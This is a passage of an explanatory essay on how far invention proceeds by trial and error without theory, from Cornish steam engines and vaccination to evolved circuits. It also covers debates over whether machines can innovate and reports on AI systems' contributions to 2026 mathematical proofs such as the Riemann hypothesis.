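Engineers were still making progress of this kind during the Industrial Revolution. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the resulting partial vacuum. Thermodynamics, the theory of how heat relates to work, came more than a century later. Sadi Carnot published its founding essay in 1824, but few people noticed it until William Thomson and Rudolf Clausius developed his ideas around 1850.

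By then engines had improved enormously. In the 1760s James Watt worked on a model Newcomen engine at the University of Glasgow and realised that it wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder after cold water had cooled it. He added a separate vessel to condense the steam, so the cylinder could stay hot.

From 1811 the engineers of Cornwall's mines published a monthly report on one another's engines, which gave details of each design and its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. Average duty rose from about 20 million in 1813 to about 60 million in the early 1840s. The economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari has described this as collective invention. It closely resembles the wheel experiment, because each engineer could see other people's designs with a score attached and copy the best ones.

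The Cornish engineers discovered that they could save coal by using steam at high pressure and letting it expand in the cylinder, but they had no agreed explanation. Carnot wrote in 1824 that attempts to improve steam engines were "still directed almost by chance". His theory, in its later form, gives the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

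The temperatures are measured from absolute zero (−273°C). With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or about 16 per cent. Steam at higher pressure is hotter, and at 150°C the limit rises to 1 − 313/423, or about 26 per cent. Real engines fell well short of these limits, but the formula explains why high pressure was worth pursuing and how much there was to gain. The Cornish engineers could not have found the limit by copying engines.

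### Do techniques stall when nobody knows why they work?

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks that this kind of ignorance eventually stops progress. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he calls the knowledge of nature behind a technique its "epistemic base". At its narrowest, the base is just the fact that the technique works. People can discover such a technique by luck and benefit from it for centuries. But they will struggle to apply it to anything else, or to improve it when they don't know which changes are worth trying. Mokyr argues that this is why bursts of invention before about 1800 tended to peter out, and why the growth of scientific knowledge made later progress last.

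A narrow base also makes it harder to cope with change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes this point about individuals. Someone who copies a technique without learning why it works can keep succeeding while conditions stay the same, but may not know how to adjust when the usual materials run out.

Vaccination fits Mokyr's account well. In 1796 Edward Jenner scratched matter from a cowpox sore into the arm of an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps. Jenner later exposed him to smallpox, and the boy did not develop the disease. Jenner knew nothing of viruses or the immune system. His method spread around the world and saved a great many lives, but for almost 90 years there was no vaccine against any other human disease. Cowpox happened to be a mild natural relative of smallpox, and nobody knew how to find or make an equivalent for rabies.

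Louis Pasteur believed that specific microbes cause specific diseases, so he looked for ways to weaken them in the laboratory. Between 1879 and 1885 he and his colleagues produced vaccines for chicken cholera, anthrax and rabies. Pasteur was wrong about why they worked, since he thought at first that the weakened microbes used up some nutrient in the body that the dangerous ones would need, but his partly mistaken theory was enough to restart progress in vaccination.

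Steam is a harder case for Mokyr, because the engine kept improving for more than a century before anyone had a theory of it. He can answer that some epistemic base existed, even if it was narrow. Experimenters in the seventeenth century had shown that the atmosphere exerts pressure. Watt measured how much steam his model used and discussed the results with Joseph Black, the chemist who discovered that boiling water absorbs heat without getting hotter. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because no case can count against it if historians decide how wide a base was after seeing how far the technique got.

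Trial and error seems to go furthest without understanding when trials are cheap, failures do little harm, and results are clear. An engineer could alter a steam engine's valve and learn from the next month's coal bill whether the change had helped. Someone looking for a vaccine without a theory had no obvious place to start, and a bad guess could kill the patient.

Theory eventually opened up possibilities that tinkering had not. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel set out to design an engine as close as possible to Carnot's limit. Much of his original plan proved unworkable, and he spent years on prototypes. But in an 1897 test, his engine turned about 26 per cent of the fuel's energy into work, far more than the steam engines of the day.

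### Designs that no engineer drew

Since the 1960s, researchers have also used computers to do trial and error. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a set of random designs and scores each one. It then combines the better designs, makes small random changes, and scores the results, repeating this for many generations.

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit on a reconfigurable chip, which lets software rearrange its connections. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, keeping its output high for one and low for the other. Thompson allowed it 100 of the chip's logic cells and no clock. This made the task very difficult by normal standards, because each cell reacts in billionths of a second and the circuit had to distinguish intervals many thousands of times longer.

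Thompson specified the task, the scoring rule and the part of the chip to use. The algorithm worked with 50 designs at a time, each a string of 1,800 ones and zeros, and the computer tested every design on the real chip. After two or three weeks and a few thousand generations, the algorithm had produced a circuit that distinguished the tones almost perfectly. Fewer than 40 of the 100 cells contributed to the circuit's behavior. A few of these had no wired path by which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them.

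The circuit apparently relied on physical effects that chip designers normally try to exclude. It became unreliable outside the temperature range in which it had evolved, and it did worse when Thompson loaded it onto a different part of the same chip. He and Paul Layzell later worked out much of how it functioned, though not every detail of the physics. With such a narrow epistemic base, nobody could predict where else the circuit would work.

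Ten years later, in March 2006, NASA launched an evolved antenna on Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden specified the radio frequencies, the directions in which the antenna had to send and receive, and the space it had to fit, about 15 centimetres high and wide. Their algorithm evolved short programs for bending wire, and a simulator calculated how each resulting antenna would perform. The winning design looked like a mangled paper clip. The team reported that a pair of the evolved antennas was 93 per cent efficient, compared with 38 per cent for a pair of the conventional antennas originally planned.

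Engineers understood this antenna better than Thompson's circuit in one important respect. They could predict its performance from the known equations of electromagnetism and check the prediction by measurement. But they had no simple explanation for why it needed those particular bends, and probably none of them would have designed it that way.

These cases show that not every advance requires somebody to understand why it works, but people were still necessary to all of them. Tukanoan cooks and Cornish engineers carried out the trials themselves and decided what to keep. Thompson and the NASA team left both jobs to a computer, but they chose the goal, the range of possible designs and the rule for picking a winner. The NASA team later had to revise its goal, because NASA changed the satellites' planned orbit after the team had evolved a suitable antenna, and the new orbit required a different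 radio pattern. The old scoring rule would have kept favouring antennas for the old orbit, so the team rewrote it and had a new design in about a month.

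## What do cognitive scientists say people can do that machines cannot?

When computers evolved Thompson's circuit and NASA's antenna, people decided what the computers should search for. Some cognitive scientists think this reflects abilities that machines lack, and several management scholars, sociologists and AI researchers agree. They say people can form theories that go against the evidence, find things out instead of passing on what is already known, make conceptual leaps, and use skills that nobody can fully write down.

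Few cognitive scientists say that no machine could ever do these things. Their arguments are mostly about the machines that existed when they wrote, and parts of those arguments are already out of date.

### Theories that go against the evidence

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that a language model's answers tend to follow the majority view in its training text. They suggest that a model trained on everything published by 1633 would have rejected Galileo's claim that the Earth goes around the Sun. People can hold a belief that existing data don't support, work out a causal theory of how it could be true, and run experiments to produce the missing data. They call this mismatch between data and belief "data-belief asymmetry" and consider it essential to new knowledge.

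Their main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and that the heaviest struggle to take off. He concluded that human flight was impossible, and Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, had no faith in it either. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 after a crash. In 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew, Samuel Langley's machine failed in public, and the New York Times guessed that success would take one to ten million years. Wilbur Wright described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

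The Wrights studied why earlier machines had failed and divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, but the Wrights watched how birds position their wings in a turn. When their 1901 glider produced far less lift than they expected, they checked the formula that engineers used:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k accounts for the density of the air. Many engineers still used an eighteenth-century value for k of 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour). The Wrights calculated about 0.0033 from their own flights, so the old value overstated lift by roughly 50%. They then built a wind tunnel and measured the coefficients of many small model wings.

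Felin and Holweg admit that they chose this case because it suits their argument. It is also less clear than they suggest. Lilienthal and Langley believed in flight as firmly as the Wrights did, so belief alone doesn't explain who succeeded. And the failures were weaker evidence against flight than they seemed. Suppose someone starts out undecided, at 50 per cent, and thinks that even if flight is possible, each early attempt has a 99 per cent chance of failing. After 100 failures, the probability that flight is possible is:

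0.99¹⁰⁰ ÷ (0.99¹⁰⁰ + 1) ≈ 0.27

A 27 per cent chance would easily justify a few years' work. A machine that matched its beliefs to the evidence could therefore have reason to try building an aeroplane, if its developers had built it to pursue projects that will probably fail.

Hunter (2024), in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, makes two other objections to an early draft. The first is that a language model's apparent beliefs depend on the role it is given. When Hunter asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether a table is conscious, it answered no, but when he told it to answer as a creative scientist, it answered that tables might have some rudimentary awareness. This objection is weak because stating an unpopular idea is much easier than picking one that deserves years of work. The second objection is better. An experiment is a sequence of actions, so a model that can learn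 which word should come next might also learn which action should come next. Hunter agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model must be able to act on the world to discover anything new about it. AI agents can now act on the world by running code, simulations and some laboratory equipment.

The broadest version of the argument, Felin and Holweg's claim that a language model cannot "generate new knowledge or solve new problems", is out of date. As a test of solving new problems, they pointed to Chollet's ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the hidden rule and applies it to another grid. Their paper appeared online on 3 December 2024. On 20 December the organisation that runs the ARC competition announced that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with much more computing power. A language model has since produced new knowledge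 as well. Guillen (2026) reports in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that in September 2026 OpenAI announced an internal language model's result about the equations of fluid flow, which showed that a solution can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

Felin and Holweg acknowledge in a footnote that future systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they describe. That leaves a narrower claim, that a machine won't take up an unpopular theory on its own and pursue it until there is evidence for it. An AI agent could refute this by choosing a hypothesis that most experts reject, designing experiments to test it and turning out to be right. It would have to do so repeatedly, because if thousands of agents each pursue a different odd idea, one will probably be right by chance.

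### Finding things out or passing them on

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large AI models to writing, print, libraries and markets, and think it is a mistake to see them as individual minds. A market price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know, and people can use it without knowing the details. A language model similarly summarises text that many people have written, so someone who asks it for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

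On this view, progress needs both imitation, which spreads existing knowledge, and innovation, which adds to it through contact with the world. This fits the history of bows and steam engines, where copying was useful because some people also changed the designs. Language models are extremely good at imitation, but learning to predict text doesn't make a model check claims against the world.

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) tested whether people and language models could find new uses for everyday objects. They asked 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with a compass but which doesn't help; a round-bottomed teapot, which someone could trace around; and a stove. Other problems followed the same pattern. In a separate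 task, participants chose the object that went best with the usual tool, so the ruler was the right answer.

GPT-4 matched associated objects about as well as adults did (83.3 per cent against 84.9), but it did worse at finding a substitute that would work. The older text-davinci-003 chose the working object 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing, so word associations were evidently leading it to the wrong answer.

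For *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 new problems of this kind so that models could not have seen the answers during training. Each problem offered four objects, two of which were misleadingly associated with the task, and a harder version offered nine. For example, the best object for carrying water without a glass was a swimming cap. When told to assess each object in turn, GPT-3.5 chose the cap in 10 per cent of attempts, often rejecting it because swimming caps keep water out. GPT-4o chose it every time. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the object that would work.

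| | Yiu and colleagues, 3 objects | Gjerde and colleagues, 4 objects | Gjerde and colleagues, 9 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 95.7 | 88.2 | 79.1 |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 85.2 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4 | 75.9 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 81.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o, assessing each object in turn | not tested | 86.0 | not tested |
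| Blind guessing | 33.3 | 25.0 | 11.1 |

With four objects, the difference between adults and GPT-4o was too small to be statistically clear when the model assessed each object in turn. Gjerde and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 was closer to the children than the children were to the adults in the earlier experiment, and nobody concludes that children can't innovate. The models still failed on one problem. Most people saw that a ruler could cut a cucumber into cubes, but GPT-4o usually chose a vegetable peeler. Perhaps people learn this by handling rulers and cucumbers, although one question out of 20 is weak evidence.

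GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the 2023 result is weak evidence of what machines can do now. Choosing from a list is also easier than thinking of the teapot unprompted, for both people and machines.

Yiu and colleagues also describe a test that comes closer to research. A "blicket detector" is a machine that lights up when certain blocks, alone or in combination, are placed on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them. Language models of the time were given written descriptions of the children's trials and failed to work out the rule. In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues let newer models choose their own trials. The models reliably found rules in which one block was enough but struggled with combinations, an apparent bias that human adults tend to share. They did better when the researchers had them list possible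 rules and eliminate those that the trials ruled out.

The most serious problem for the cultural-technology view is that developers no longer train models only to imitate. They now also use reinforcement learning, which Yiu and colleagues themselves consider closer to truth-seeking because the system acts and learns from the results. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle find things out as people do, since human brains manage it. Farrell and Shalizi still defended the main idea in 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, take a position in between, that models extrapolate from patterns in their training data in a direction set by the prompt. That allows some novelty without crediting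 models with advanced reasoning.

Guillen, a mathematician, applies the cultural-technology view to AI's new results in mathematics. He thinks mathematicians as a community should take pride in these results because the models learned from their work. That is reasonable, but learning from earlier work doesn't distinguish machines from people. Newton built on Kepler's work, and people still credit him with discoveries. If any new result counts as passing on older ideas, no result could refute the cultural-technology view. A fair test would need rules that nobody has written about, which the blicket detector is meant to provide. If a model could work out the hidden rules of many unfamiliar machines in as few trials as a child needs, it would be making discoveries by the researchers' own standard.

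### Conceptual leaps

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a more specific claim. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds, which Peirce explained with a bag of beans:

- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag, so they are white.
- **Induction** finds a rule from cases. Every bean taken from this bag so far has been white, so probably they all are.
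- **Abduction** proposes an explanation. These beans are white, and all the beans in that bag are white, so perhaps they came from the bag.

Abduction can also produce a completely new rule. Zahavy thinks language models cannot make this "jump", though he grants that they are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction.

His example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of two objects, the floor rises to meet both at once, as if they were falling under gravity. Einstein proposed that, within a small enough region, the effects of gravity and acceleration are the same. He published the final equations in 1915, after years of mathematical work.

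Zahavy argues that a machine looking for errors in predictions would have had almost no reason to start developing general relativity, because Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit, but astronomers could explain that by supposing there was an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. Adding a planet was a much smaller change than redesigning space and time. Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly have derived general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not have produced the assumptions, because Einstein got them by imagining physical sensations.

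However, Zahavy also says that Einstein was reacting to a conflict between theories. Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, while electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could plausibly spot such a contradiction, so a system that searched for conflicts between theories could have found the problem Einstein started from. He calls language models "structurally incapable" of producing the new assumption needed to solve it, but his evidence is a single historical case and an account of how Einstein thought. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) introduced a new test of abduction in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* because they think language models' ability at it "remains poorly understood".

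Even if Zahavy is right, people would not be necessary in principle. He expects machines to make such leaps using world models, AI systems that simulate an environment and let an agent act in it. An agent could cut the simulated lift's cable and see what happens. He limits this proposal to the physical sciences, so a new idea in mathematics wouldn't count against it.

One way to test Zahavy's claim is to train a language model only on text from before 1907 and see whether it proposes that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. If it did, that would refute the claim, as long as the training data included no later text. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1907 than developers use to train a modern model.

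### When the better theory predicts worse

Other people think that ideas are now plentiful and the hard part is knowing which to keep. The mathematician Terence Tao argued this in *Terence Tao*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He doubted that coming up with hypotheses is still the bottleneck, since AI has made it almost effortless. Somebody then has to decide which of a thousand theories deserves attention, and the evidence available at the time can be misleading.

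In 1543, Copernicus proposed that the planets orbit the Sun. Tao told Patel that this theory was at first much less accurate than Ptolemy's, which astronomers had been adjusting for over a thousand years. That may overstate the difference, since the historian Owen Gingerich found errors of similar size in planetary tables based on the two theories. Either way, Copernicus's theory didn't gain acceptance by predicting better, and it became clearly more accurate only after Johannes Kepler revised it.

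Kepler's own route was not straightforward. He first proposed that the spacing of the six known planets matched the five regular solids, such as the cube, nested inside one another. Tycho Brahe's observations, which were about ten times more precise than earlier ones, showed that this was wrong by around 10 per cent. Kepler spent years on the same data before he found that the planets move in ellipses. Later he found a rule connecting the length of a planet's year with its average distance from the Sun:

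(year in Earth years)² = (distance in Earth–Sun distances)³

Under Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's orbital period in years equals the cube of its average distance from the Sun, measured in Earth-Sun distances. For Mars, 1.88² and 1.52³ are both about 3.5. Patel compared Kepler to a language model with its randomness turned up, trying one odd relationship after another until the data confirmed one. Tao agreed that Kepler must have gone through many ideas, but gave equal credit to Brahe's data.

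A good fit isn't always a reliable guide either. In the eighteenth century Johann Bode promoted another formula for the planets' distances. It fitted the known planets, and later Uranus and the asteroid Ceres when astronomers discovered them. But it put Neptune at 38.8 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the true figure is about 30. Kepler had data on only six planets, yet his rule turned out to follow from Newton's law of gravity, while Bode's appears to have been a coincidence.

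This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which needs a score soon enough to train on. Rewarding a system for accurate predictions in 1543 would not have led it to favor Copernicus's theory, and the better predictions came more than 60 years later. Tao added that an idea's value also depends on what other people later do with it. He said judging it "may never be something that you can just reinforcement learn".

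People didn't get quick feedback either, and most judged badly. Few sixteenth-century astronomers accepted that the Earth really moves. The theory survived because a few disagreed with the rest and kept working on it, which is better evidence that varied opinions are valuable than that human judgement is reliable. Developers could imitate this by having different AI agents pursue different theories, although someone would still have to decide how long to fund each one.

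Developers could also use history to test a model's judgement. They could train it on text up to a certain date, ask it which new ideas will matter, and compare its answers with what happened later. Tao himself suggested looking for traces of fruitful ideas in citations. There have been few scientific revolutions to learn from, and current benchmarks of research judgement mostly cover smaller decisions, such as which experiment to run next. But if a model regularly identified theories that looked poor at the time and later succeeded, without also choosing many that failed, Tao's doubt would be hard to maintain.

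### Skill that nobody can write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea of tacit knowledge in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to one side turns the handlebars to that side. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a rider going twice as fast should turn a quarter as sharply. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone stay upright.

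The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in physics. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser developed in Canada. Nobody he studied got one working from published information alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, and even that was not always enough. For instance, some wires had to be very short, but a circuit diagram doesn't show wire length, and the first builders didn't always know it mattered.

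Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in 1995, after interviewing American weapons designers. Computer programs could not fully predict an explosion, so designers relied on judgement built up over years of designing and testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if this work stopped for long enough, the skill would die out and nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented". They noted that countries took years to build their first bomb even when they had detailed information from earlier programmes. This evidence is suggestive at best, because making the uranium or plutonium also takes years.

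In the 2000s the United States tried to resume making a secret warhead material known as Fogbank, but the new batches didn't work properly. Engineers eventually found that the original process had left in an impurity the material needed, and that modern cleaning removed it. The original workers had not known about the impurity and could not have passed the information on even by demonstration, so a detailed chemical record would have been more useful than a retired expert.

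Tacit knowledge, or skill that people can't put into words, was a serious obstacle for programs written by hand, because a programmer has to state the rules. It is much less of an obstacle for machines that learn from examples. A trained neural network also stores skill that nobody can put into words, but developers can copy it. AlphaGo Zero learned to recognize good moves with an intuition that Go players had thought took a lifetime to develop.

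Robots have started to learn manual skills in the same way. In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere taught a pair of inexpensive robot arms to do delicate jobs such as slotting in a battery. After about ten minutes of human demonstrations for each job, the arms succeeded 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In 2025 a team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University trained a surgical robot on recordings of surgeons' work. The robot then carried out a 17-step part of gallbladder removal on eight organs taken from pigs, without a person controlling its movements. These results show that machines can learn some hand skills, though the pig organs didn't bleed or move as a living patient's would.

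A technique is harder to record when nobody knows which details matter. Collins later described how Russian physicists measured how long a sapphire crystal vibrates after being set ringing. Western groups could not match the result for about 20 years, until researchers from Glasgow worked alongside the Russians. The crystal hung from a fine thread that needed a little grease, which one of the Russians sometimes applied by drawing the thread across his nose. A camera would have recorded this only if somebody had thought to film the preparation as well as the measurement.

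Collins argues that some knowledge belongs to a community, and that a machine could keep up with the community's changing conventions only by taking part in it. Examples include how cyclists and drivers expect one another to behave in traffic, and how much checking physicists expect before they trust a result. He makes a weaker claim about bodily skill, which he doesn't think is permanently beyond machines. Language models already learn many conventions from text, and an agent that works with a research group every day might learn others, so machines may be able to meet Collins's condition of taking part.

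One way to test the argument would be to give a robotic laboratory only the published papers on a newly invented instrument and see whether it could get the instrument working. None of the human teams in Collins's laser study got a laser working from published papers alone.

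## What did people contribute to the proofs that AI produced in 2026?

Mathematics is the clearest test of how much human thinking AI still needs, because a proof requires no laboratory and a computer can check it. In 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and in one case for 167 years. People can contribute to such a proof by choosing the problem, suggesting an approach, finding the decisive step, checking the argument or writing it up. The number of these tasks that people did varied widely from proof to proof.

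### The unit-distance disproof

In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI counts this as the first time a language model settled a somewhat famous problem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Ten points in a row, each one unit from the next, give nine such pairs. A suitably scaled square grid gives more, but for large *n* the number of pairs still grows more slowly than *n* to the power 1.01, or any other fixed power above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

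The model used algebraic number theory to find arrangements that do. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper to explain it. The idea came from the model, while people supplied the question and much of the explanation.

### A record from a non-mathematician's prompt

The next case, which concerns the Riemann zeta function, is unusually well documented. The function takes complex numbers, which have a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, and its zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single vertical line, called the critical line. Nobody could prove this, so mathematicians tried to show that at least a certain fraction of these zeros lie on the line. They had proved it for one third of them by 1974 and for five twelfths,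 about 41.7 per cent, by 2020.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. His messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

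An appendix to the resulting paper, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026), describes the search. The model told each agent to test its ideas on similar functions for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false, because an argument that also "proved" the hypothesis for those functions had to contain a mistake. One agent tried to put an upper limit on a certain quantity, but its method gave nothing useful. It then noticed that counting the opposite quantity seemed to put at least half the zeros on the line. The model replied that this was probably wrong and sent it to three reviewing agents, each looking for a different kind of error. They found none. Sumner then asked whether the figure could go higher, and a new agent raised it to two thirds.

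The two thirds came from an argument that Hugh Montgomery had published in 1973. A zero can count more than once, just as *x* = 3 is a double root of (*x* − 3)² = 0. Call the number of times it counts *m*, and let *N* be the total with repeats included, so that the *m*'s add up to *N*. Montgomery showed that the squares of the *m*'s add up to at most about 4/3 of *N*. Now 2*m* − *m*² is 1 for a zero that counts once, 0 for one that counts twice, and negative for the rest. Its sum over all the zeros can't exceed the number that count once, so:

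zeros that count once ≥ 2*N* − (4/3)*N* = (2/3)*N*

But Montgomery had to assume the Riemann hypothesis, under which every zero is already on the line. Other mathematicians had since shown that his calculation with prime numbers doesn't need the assumption, and two of them, Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya, had asked in print what would follow if someone could remove it from the rest of his proof. Claude's paper removes it by replacing Montgomery's sum with an inequality about matrices, and gets the same two thirds for zeros on the line.

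After ten rounds of its own review, the model wrote that the result needed a human number theorist. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the argument, related it to earlier work and took responsibility for presenting it. Another colleague, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a Lean version. Goldston and Brian Conrey, both experts on these zeros, read the manuscript.

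Sumner contributed no mathematics, so the paper is generous in calling him its human co-author "in every meaningful sense". He kept the work going after the model had said that believing harder wouldn't produce a proof, and his question about a higher figure helped. But a short program could have sent most of his messages. The result owes more to the people who wrote the papers it drew on. The acknowledgments credit four of them with posing the question and supplying every ingredient from analysis.

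### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

OpenAI's September result about fluid flow concerned whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each. OpenAI was the first AI company to solve one.

Competition had a lot to do with why OpenAI chose the problem. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, Alpöge posted a cryptic two-word message on 31 August, and people at OpenAI took it to mean that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. The next day OpenAI set a powerful model to work on a group of mathematical problems, using millions of dollars' worth of computing. It announced its solution a week later.

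Alpöge had spent a year on the same problem, in a personal capacity, with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Buckmaster posted their progress on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, and that Lean played a major part in both projects.

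Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI started working on the proof after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem, Scientific American reported. He also alleged that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, and OpenAI denied them all.

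The dispute bears on how much of the thinking OpenAI's agents did. If they started with a hint about the method, people supplied the approach and the agents carried it out remarkably fast. If the company had heard only that somebody was close, the agents may have found the approach themselves. Even a rumour, though, can help a company choose, from many hard problems, one that is likely to repay the money spent on it. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

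### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once, a release mathematicians now call "The Drop". Reports of its size range from 372 results to 722 papers. Both figures can be right if many results came with more than one paper. Understanding AI reports 706 "significant results", but that is so close to the number of papers that it is probably a similar count. The safer estimate of how many separate results the release established is 372.

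One of them was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which every rule links two variables, so that choosing a value for one fixes the other. Assuming that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, Khot conjectured that no efficient method can reliably tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. If so, the standard approximate methods for many practical problems are already about as good as any efficient method can be. OpenAI released a Lean version of the proof too.

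Another was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros of the zeta function are all at least some fixed distance from the edge of the strip in which they could lie. The full Riemann hypothesis puts them all on the line down the middle. OpenAI published this proof with a 199-page paper that the AI had written, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

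People had posed the problems long before AI solved them, and OpenAI decided to use its computing power on them. There were hundreds of results, so nobody could have guided each proof the way a supervisor guides a thesis. Most of the human work on the mathematics came afterwards, when specialists studied the proofs to see how they worked.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis limits the error in a standard formula for counting primes. The formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, and it is wrong by only 38,262. The hypothesis limits the error at a trillion to about 1.1 million. For the first N whole numbers, the limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of N.

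Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the note in which he describes how he and Claude divided the work. He began with a toy setting, a simplified problem where ideas are easier to try out. It contained two quite different ideas he wanted to combine, one of them already new and surprising. He then "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting", and from there Claude "far outpaced me".

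The proof descends from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, in which whole numbers give way to something more like polynomials. Stepanov's problem comes down to counting the points on a curve, and his trick works roughly like this:

1. Build a polynomial that equals zero at every one of the points, and make each of these zeros count many times, say 20.
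2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, with repeats included.
3. There can therefore be at most 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 points.

A mathematician can show that a polynomial's zero counts 20 times by differentiating the polynomial repeatedly. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so this method doesn't carry over to ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another and replaces one more repeat. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting how long the chain should be. For a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, the chain needed about √*X* lifts, or a million for the primes up to a trillion. He wrote that this would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that it was one of tens of such moments.

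Press reports disagree about who thought of the chain. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) credits Claude, while Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length. The note says that ideas from the toy setting "led us to examine chaining theta lifts", which doesn't settle whose idea it was.

The work took six weeks. Its timeline, which Alpöge says Claude compiled, begins on 6 October with the "Stepanov determinant". Mowshowitz identifies this as an OpenAI announcement, so another company's AI helped to start the proof that Claude helped to finish. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that by 20 October the pair were trying various methods, including some to do with the distribution of primes. They made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several methods, and the next day they reached the generalised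 Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

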